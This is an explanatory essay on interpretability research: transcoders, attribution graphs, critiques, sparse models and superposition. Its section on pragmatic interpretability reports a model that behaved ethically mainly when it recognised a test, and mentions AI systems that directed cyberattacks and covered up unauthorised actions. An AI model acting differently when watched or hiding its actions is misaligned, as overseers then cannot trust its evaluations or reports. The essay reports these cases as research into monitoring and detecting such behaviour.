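To see how features affect one another, researchers use a relative of the autoencoder called a transcoder. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations it receives, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. The transcoder can therefore stand in for the layer, with features replacing the neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. A feature's activation is zero until its input passes a threshold. The quantity that training reduces has the same two parts as before:

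loss = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · w · a)

Here y is the real output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the transcoder's version of it, and the first sum runs over the layers. The second sum runs over the features, where a is a feature's activation and w is the overall size of its outgoing weights. The researchers choose λ and c. Because tanh rises from zero and flattens out just below one, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the features in use.

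The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features. On average, 235 of them are active for each token, and the reconstruction error is about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also studied an 18-layer research model, whose largest transcoder has 10 million features, 88 of them active per token, and an error of about 11.5%. When they replaced all of the research model's neurons with this transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in half of the cases. This test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

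Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more or less likely. Features close to the input or the output are usually easy to label because they tend to respond to particular words or promote them. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label. Labels can also be wrong, and Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in their own when they studied addition, where they could check a feature on every possible sum.

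### Tracing one answer

A stand-in that matches the original half the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real output as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and keep them fixed. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. Because the researchers forced this match, it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

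Fixing the attention patterns keeps the arithmetic simple. The total input to a feature becomes a sum of separate contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes:

contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 2, and a weight of 0.3 connects it to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The Texas feature then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the "Austin" feature. This is the same calculation as for the three-input neuron. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions, with the prompt's tokens at one end and the possible next tokens at the other.

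Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the unimportant ones. Some parts affect the answer only through a chain of others, which means the program has to take account of routes of every length. It ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative, and rescales the arrows into each node so that they add up to one. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, then A² covers the two-step routes, A³ the three-step routes, and so on, and the total influence is

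B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number one. The program keeps the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the answer. With the usual settings, about a tenth of the nodes remain, and the graph accounts for about 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes it can account for, from 0.87 to 0.70.

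Finally, the researchers group features with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried worked well enough. The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by turning groups of features up or down in that model and checking whether the other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

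Lindsey and colleagues found the two steps in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate a group of features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital of some kind. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". Each group contains narrower features. According to Batson, the Texas group includes some that respond to discussions of Texas politics and others that respond to phrases like "everything's bigger in Texas".

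The researchers then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the "say a capital" group and had little effect on the Texas group. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

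The feature swap is a better test. The researchers first replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the sentence, and the model completed it with "Sacramento". They noted which features represented California, then activated those features in the original Dallas sentence and suppressed the Texas ones. The model again answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, but some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

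A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not have produced the capital of California. Someone who had seen only the graph could have predicted the new answer without running the model, so on this small scale the explanation passes de Regt's test for understanding.

The graph also has arrows that go directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine the two-step inference with a shortcut. When someone at the Stanford talk suggested that the words might just occur together often, Batson replied that Houston also occurs with Dallas and the model doesn't say Houston. But he granted that "Dallas" and "capital" might be enough to produce "Austin" without the Texas step. The swap shows that the Texas features can determine which capital the model names, but it doesn't measure how much the normal answer depends on them.

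Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the model fixed while they intervene, which guarantees that certain direct effects on earlier features will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, where a match is not guaranteed.

A researcher might have guessed the Dallas mechanism in advance, so another of the team's findings makes a better case for exploring without a guess. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different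 line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample of successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. These cases show that some answers have mechanisms people can describe, but we can't infer that most do.

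Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They affect other parts of the graph, but the graph doesn't show where they come from or what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is particularly unwelcome because unusual inputs are often the ones people most want explained.

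The fixed attention patterns leave a different gap. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model drew on that word because "Aunt" came before it the first time. When the model picks 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces its answer, "B", mainly to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", and omits the step in which the model recognised the right date. Ameisen and colleagues say that for many prompts this makes their graphs essentially useless.

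Researchers have been working on attention since then. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes a set of transcoders for GPT-2 that replaces the attention patterns as well as the MLP layers.

Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding is how complex the mechanisms are, even in simple cases. They think a faithful description of the model would need an overwhelmingly large graph, which is close to what Lillicrap and Kording predicted for complete descriptions. The Dallas result shows that an account of one answer can be much shorter, though the short account leaves out the shortcut and many smaller influences.

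### A microprocessor in the laboratory

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard neuroscience methods to study a chip that engineers understand completely. If the methods worked, they should lead to something like the account in an engineering textbook. In that account, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

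The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I. A nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Other engineers had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced all the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built an exact simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

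They began with a standard experiment in brain research: damage one part and see what the animal can no longer do. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. The transistors that stopped only one game carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, that the other two games happened not to need. A neuroscientist could wrongly conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

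Other methods misled them in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, much as visual neurons respond to certain stimuli, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but identifying them doesn't explain how the chip computes.

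Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding, and that more data would not have helped.

The result undermines part of Olah's case. The researchers had a complete wiring diagram, a recording of every part, unlimited interventions and a perfect copy, which covers most of the advantages in the table. Decoding artificial networks can do better only if they offer some further advantage.

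Language models give researchers better control over the task than the chip did. Jonas and Kording say that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. Their chip was running games, which use most of its abilities at once. With a language model, researchers can choose a prompt that needs only a couple of steps and change a single word, as with Dallas and Oakland.

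The experiments can also test a more specific prediction than the chip study did. If a game fails to start without a particular transistor, that shows only that the game needed the transistor, which could be true for many reasons. In the feature swap, researchers predicted a particular new answer, and the model gave it. Jonas and Kording also looked for meaning in individual transistors, whereas a transcoder doesn't assume that single physical parts are the right unit and searches for combinations that may be easier to interpret.

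These replies answer the experiment with damaged transistors well, but they are weaker against its more general warning. Jonas and Kording could see that their results were misleading because they already knew how the chip worked. Nobody has a comparable account of Claude, so a feature with the wrong label could pass for a discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known before trusting them on a brain, and the same advice applies to trained networks. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* partly does this by applying circuit tracing to a task where a model has to supply a year later than the one given. Earlier researchers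 had worked out only part of the mechanism for that task, so it is a weaker check than a chip.

### Watching the network grow

Saphra accepts the comparison with biology but thinks most researchers who try to decode networks have taken the wrong lesson from it, because they study the finished network as an anatomist studies a body. She adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, and says nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of gradient descent.

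Her main worry is vestigial structure, which the human appendix is popularly thought to be. Some image networks develop neurons that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the networks performed better, even though the neurons seem obviously necessary.

Switching off neurons in a finished network might not have revealed this. Saphra gives the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may have little to do with French but interact strongly with many other parts, so that removing it disrupts the model in many ways. She would look for further evidence in whether the structure and the ability appear together during training, as they should if one is responsible for the other. In one kind of language model, she and her colleagues saw a particular internal structure form just before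 the model rapidly improved at some difficult points of grammar. They have also trained the same network many times from different random starting weights, to see whether the copies that develop a structure are the ones that behave in a certain way.

Biologists can't rerun evolution like this, so it is another advantage over neuroscience. But it is expensive for large models, and companies rarely release the intermediate versions that such studies need. The swap from Texas to California helps researchers learn what the finished model does, even if nobody knows how the Texas features arose. The training history matters more when they want to know whether a structure is necessary, or whether another model is likely to develop it.

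In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully understanding models used to be the main long-term aim of Anthropic's team, but that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

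## The case for a more modest goal, or for networks built to be read

Anthropic's team has moved away from full understanding as its main aim, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2025. Earlier that year, two critics urged the whole field to spend less on taking networks apart. They all still want to look inside networks, but they seek less complete knowledge that they hope will be more useful. Other researchers still want complete explanations and propose training a different kind of network to get them.

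### Starting from the top

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott start from the premise that a large network is a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists rarely make sense of such systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists, for example, look for higher-level patterns instead of following individual molecules of air, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think that people who study networks should do the same.

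Like Sarkar, they also point to the size of the models. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the weights. This leaves open whether a paragraph could explain one of the model's answers.

Their next point, which is harder to answer, is that much of a model's complexity deals with unusual cases that no simple rule gets right. A short explanation is most likely to omit these cases, and they are also where accidents tend to happen, so an explanation that is correct for the 99 inputs in 100 that are ordinary may be of little use for safety. When Anthropic studied the scrambled request for malicious software, the attribution graph consisted mostly of error nodes, which fits this worry well.

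Hendrycks and Hiscott think past research supports their view. In 2021, researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT, an early language model, and found a convincing pattern in them. When they used sentences from another dataset, the same neuron responded to something quite different. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The team found a group of parts that seemed responsible, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

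Hendrycks and Hiscott are too harsh when they conclude that the returns from all this work have been "roughly nonexistent". They don't discuss attribution graphs, and the swap from Texas to California produced the answer that the researchers' account of the model predicted. But the task was small, and Anthropic's researchers called their published cases a biased sample.

The critics instead recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. A common method is to run a model on two sets of texts that differ in a single respect, such as true and false statements, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. If the activations were just two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, the difference would be (2, −1). Researchers can treat this difference as a direction and measure how far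 a new text's activations lie along it, or add it to the activations to change what the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest, more resistant to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge.

Researchers can use such a direction without knowing how the model computes it or what later layers do with it, which makes the method practical but limits what it explains. They can measure and adjust a direction for honesty, but like the clock signal that Jonas and Kording found in the 6502 chip, the direction can be real without showing how the system computes anything.

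### Why DeepMind's team changed its aim

Researchers at DeepMind came to a similar view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they hoped would give a readable version of any activation (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). They judged their progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what an improvement meant. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before an autoencoder became useful.

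They learned more from predictions that could fail. For example, they expected a classifier built on a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They also got poor results when they tried to use autoencoders to make models unlearn things. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the same team found autoencoders worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

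Nanda and colleagues now recommend that researchers tie their work to a proxy task, an objective task that stands in for the real goal. Success at a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal, whereas reducing reconstruction error would not.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction that represented awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda lists this first among the cases that influenced his thinking.

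The experiment required very little understanding of the model, since nobody had to trace how it recognises a test. But it did require access to the activations, because someone who could only read the model's answers would have seen a perfect score.

Nanda and colleagues say that such work no longer counts as mechanistic interpretability, and that the name is unimportant. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". The team is milder in its joint statement, saying that nearly complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, but that they can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and don't want everyone to stop trying.

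One reader commented on the post that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. On this view, researchers who ask what their work will be good for within ten years are unlikely to make such discoveries. Another reader replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team leaves some room for curiosity, as long as researchers return to a task before they get lost. That seems reasonable, because Anthropic's researchers had not expected to find Claude planning its rhymes, and a narrow task might never have led them to it.

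Some researchers think it is too early to give up on the more ambitious goal. Cammarata, for example, now considers the outlook for explaining neurons and circuits far better than he had feared.

### What Anthropic's team wants from the inside of a model

Lindsey explains Anthropic's change mostly by a growing need to read activations. People now check models largely by reading their output, including the reasoning models write before answering. This gets less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If the trend continues, monitors will have to read activations.

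Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have recently directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way. The team also hopes to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's later behaviour.

Anthropic's researchers still expect a good deal from studying internals. They still do basic research on how models think and generalise, but they now describe models at several levels of abstraction. One of their newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ideally, such a lens would show "Texas" partway through the sentence about Dallas, but not which features produced it.

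A Jacobian is the equivalent of a gradient for many outputs, a table of the rates at which each number in one list changes as each number in another list changes. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in texts, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts each layer's activations into groups, fits a table to each group and learns how to combine the tables into one for the whole layer. In practice, this mostly means discarding the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, the new lens more reliably revealed the intermediate results in a model's reasoning.

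### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when decisions have serious consequences, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are interpretable from the start. She also holds that such models need not be less accurate in practice. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, cite her for the belief that only models designed to be explained can be explained.

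She objects to explaining a network after training because the explanation only approximates it. Suppose a bank's network decides on loans, and a short list of rules gives the same verdict for 95 applicants in 100. The rules get the network's verdict wrong for the other five, and an applicant may not know which group they are in. Even where the verdicts agree, the network may have reached its verdict for different reasons. If the rules matched the network in every case and for the right reasons, the bank could use them instead of the network.

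This argument is persuasive for loans, where the inputs are a few dozen facts about a person and a readable model may do just as well. It is less persuasive for text and images. Madsen and colleagues point out that most companies lack the expertise to design their own readable models, and that basic ones, such as decision trees, can't compete with ready-made neural networks. Readable models can also be less accurate in medicine, as the readable rules in the Pittsburgh pneumonia study were.

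Madsen and colleagues also warn that a model may be less readable than its designers intended. In some older language networks, attention gave each position in the text a weight, and people often took a high weight to mean that the word there was important. But an earlier part of the network could have mixed the words together, so the weight at a position might have little to do with the word there. Neural module networks have a similar problem. They answer a question with a short, readable program, such as "filter the items, then find the largest number", but each step is itself a small opaque network, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

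### Language models with most of their connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make whole language models readable by training them so that nearly all their weights are zero. A zero weight leaves two parts of the model unconnected, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

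The models learn from Python code in the usual way, but after each training step a program keeps only the weights in each table that are largest in size, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. It keeps nearly all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The researchers also limit the activations so that about a quarter are nonzero.

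To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation, then counted the circuit's connections. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

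The first circuit they describe decides whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 parts and 9 connections:

1. A neuron in the first MLP layer becomes active at any opening quotation mark.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
3. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.
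4. The model writes the matching mark.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket at the end, as in [1, 2], or two, as in [1, [2, 3]]. It marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method can fail because the average depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. They could also make it write too many closing brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.

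Few explanations of a language model pass de Regt's test as clearly as this one. Knowing how the model counts brackets, the researchers could predict its mistakes on inputs they had not tried. Long lists also confused dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models count brackets in a similar way.

The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, though, and each took a researcher about a day. A third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly readable. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance. For harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several parts that also do other things.

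Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The 8-billion-weight model whose arithmetic would take 500 years to read has hundreds of times as many weights as that. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. So far, Rudin's claim that readability need not reduce accuracy does not extend to language models.

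A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights in such models can be explained individually. It covers a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense model, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. The study also counts the zeros as explained, which is fair but unimpressive when nearly all the weights are zero. The result for nonzero weights is more interesting, because a single weight deep inside a dense network usually means nothing without thousands of others.

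### Can an approximation be a good explanation?

Since sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other before each layer. They trained the pair to preserve the dense model's predictions even when the calculation crosses from one model to the other partway through. In one test, the researchers edited the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type, changing it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test with the colon at the end of a line of code had a weaker effect.

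A bridged model is an approximation made after the fact, which is what Rudin objects to. The same is true of attribution graphs.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) answers this objection by accepting that such explanations are approximate but denying that this disqualifies them. Scientists often use deliberate simplifications. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false, but the law is accurate for thin gases and poor for gases that are about to condense, and engineers know when they can rely on it. Oh similarly asks people to state the limits of their explanations of networks and test them by experiment.

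He admits that many popular methods fall short. Some standard methods for ranking inputs by importance can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a network behaves. Other researchers have proved that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most models of any complexity. If Rudin's standard is perfect agreement, after-the-fact explanations will rarely meet it.

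Oh's main argument distinguishes the natural phenomenon, the network's version of it, and the explanation. Rudin compares the explanation with the network, but according to Oh, scientists often care more about how the explanation relates to nature. Suppose a network predicts which stretches of DNA produce a certain protein, and an explanation picks out one region as important. Biologists can alter that region and see whether the protein disappears. If it does, they have learned something about the cell, even if the explanation misdescribed the network.

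That is a good defence of using networks to suggest hypotheses, but it doesn't help the person who was refused a loan and wants to know what the bank's network did. Experiments on nature can't answer that question. Oh limits his argument to networks that make predictions for science, and explicitly leaves out generative models such as Claude. When researchers study a language model, the model is the phenomenon they are trying to explain, so they have to test their explanations on it.

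Part of the defence still applies. An explanation can be simple because it covers less, whereas Rudin's dilemma depends on the assumption that a simple explanation must get some cases wrong. The explanation of the bracket circuit covers only one task, yet it predicted mistakes that nobody had seen. But engineers know where the gas law stops being a good approximation, and nobody has worked out the equivalent limits for most explanations of large language models. Those explanations may fail in the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

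## Are unrelated concepts packed into the same neurons?

Attribution graphs and bridged sparse models are approximations because researchers replace a model's own parts with others that are easier to read. They do this because single neurons have often looked unreadable. For years the usual explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, but in the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that this is mostly wrong. If they are right, much of the approximation is unnecessary because people can study the original network directly.

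### Cats, cars and a shortage of neurons

A neuron is monosemantic if only one kind of thing strongly activates it, and polysemantic if several seemingly unrelated things do. The best-known polysemantic neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. It belongs to InceptionV1, the photo-labelling network in which Olah traced a car neuron back to windows and wheels. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the traditional reading that, as far as anyone can tell, cats and cars have nothing in common that the neuron could be detecting, and that it just happened to end up with two unrelated features. Batson's neuron for code, Chinese text and hemlock looked like a similar case in a language model.

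Neurons that respond to unrelated concepts are poor units for explaining a network. When a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is active, a reader can't tell whether the photograph contains a cat or a car without checking other neurons.

The superposition hypothesis is one proposed explanation of why training might produce the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe. Photographs and text contain far more things worth detecting than any network has neurons, but most of them are absent most of the time. Few sentences mention hemlock, and very few of those also contain computer code. A network that stores both features in overlapping sets of neurons will occasionally confuse them, but it has room for more features.

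### Five features in two numbers

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues illustrated superposition with a network small enough to work through by hand. It squeezes a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how active each feature is, and W is a table of weights. Multiplying x by W compresses the list, and multiplying the result by Wᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, expands it again. The list b holds a bias for each feature, and x′ is the recovered list. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible.

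Suppose there are five features, A to E, and only two numbers to hold them. W gives each feature an arrow on a flat sheet of paper. Two arrows at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a third arrow can't be at right angles to both. Keeping all five features therefore requires some interference. If the arrows are spaced evenly, neighboring arrows are 72 degrees apart. In this example, each arrow has length 1 and each bias is −0.309.

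When only A is active, with a value of 1, the squeezed version is A's arrow. The formula takes the cosine of the angle between it and each of the five arrows. That gives 1 for A, 0.309 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.809 for C and D, which are 144 degrees away. B and E aren't active, so their 0.309 is a false reading caused only by the overlap. The bias cancels it exactly but also lowers A's reading, and ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. The final output is 0.691 for A, which is below its true value of 1, and zero for the rest, which is correct.

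When A and C are active together, their contributions add up, so each has a reading of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191, which the bias pushes below zero. B lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618, or 0.309 after the bias. The network's output therefore shows B, which is inactive, and neither A nor C.

| Recovered value | A active | A and C active | A and B active | All five active |
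|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B are recovered perfectly because they are neighbours, and each adds to the other exactly what the bias subtracts. But half of the ten possible pairs are 144 degrees apart and fail as A and C do. When all five are active, the arrows cancel out and none is recovered.

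So the scheme needs features that are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active on 1 input in 100, independently of the others, only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the figure is 84%, and the network would do better to keep two features at right angles and drop the other three. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept only the most important features when features were common, and packed in more when features were rare.

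This arrangement produces polysemantic units. A's arrow is (1, 0), B's is (0.31, 0.95) and C's is (−0.81, 0.59). D's and E's first coordinates are also nonzero, so the first stored number responds to all five features. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to try to recover the five arrows from recordings of the two numbers.

The toy model shows that a network can benefit from packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons, but not that large networks do this. The evidence that they do came mainly from cases like the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

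### A second look at the old evidence

Nick Cammarata helped make the original case. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced many researchers to superposition. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that he and others had misread both that circuit and the cat-and-car neuron.

He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, a fox's pointed face, the nose of a car, a jet of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate it. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, strongly reduce its activation.

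The earlier mistake came partly from how researchers generated images, which was to start from noise and adjust it to make a neuron more active. InceptionV1 was trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, so this procedure tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not they are needed to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and also looked for what suppresses the neuron most.

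In the 2019 circuit, a car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which a later layer would read back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, such as the front of a car or a dog looking at the photographer. Their signals then feed into the circuits for recognising cars and dogs. This was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

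The support for the V-shape reading comes from cases beyond cats and cars. It also fits flames and sprays of water, which nobody would have predicted from the label "cats and cars", and it explains why round objects have the opposite effect. Without these cases, it would be little more than a guess, because people can easily find something that two things have in common after the fact. For example, cats and cars also both have pairs of shiny round objects at the front.

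### Retraining the network

An experiment by Cammarata suggests that a shortage of neurons doesn't explain why InceptionV1's deep layers are hard to interpret. He retrained the network with design improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, but kept its size and training data the same. If a shortage of neurons were the cause, the new version should also have been hard to interpret. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the new version, and he found the rest of the network broadly readable too.

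This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause the mixing of unrelated concepts in this network. Cammarata attributes the mixing to ordinary faults in the old design, made worse by weak tools for inspecting the results.

He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. All were broadly readable, but each neuron in the smaller ones covered a broader category. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular cars.

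雷峰网 describes a more extreme experiment, in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so signals couldn't bypass the narrow layer. People could still interpret all ten neurons, which they shouldn't have been able to do if networks respond to a lack of space by packing unrelated features into the same neurons. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a larger collection.

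The result is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because curves are a poor test case. The toy model packs features together only if they are rarely active at the same time, and most photographs contain curves at many angles. With features this common, even the toy model would drop detail rather than let them overlap. A better test would squeeze a layer whose features are rare, such as the names of minor politicians in a language model. Cammarata's 300-fold comparison is stronger in this respect, since most photographs don't contain a car.

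### Neurons that branch

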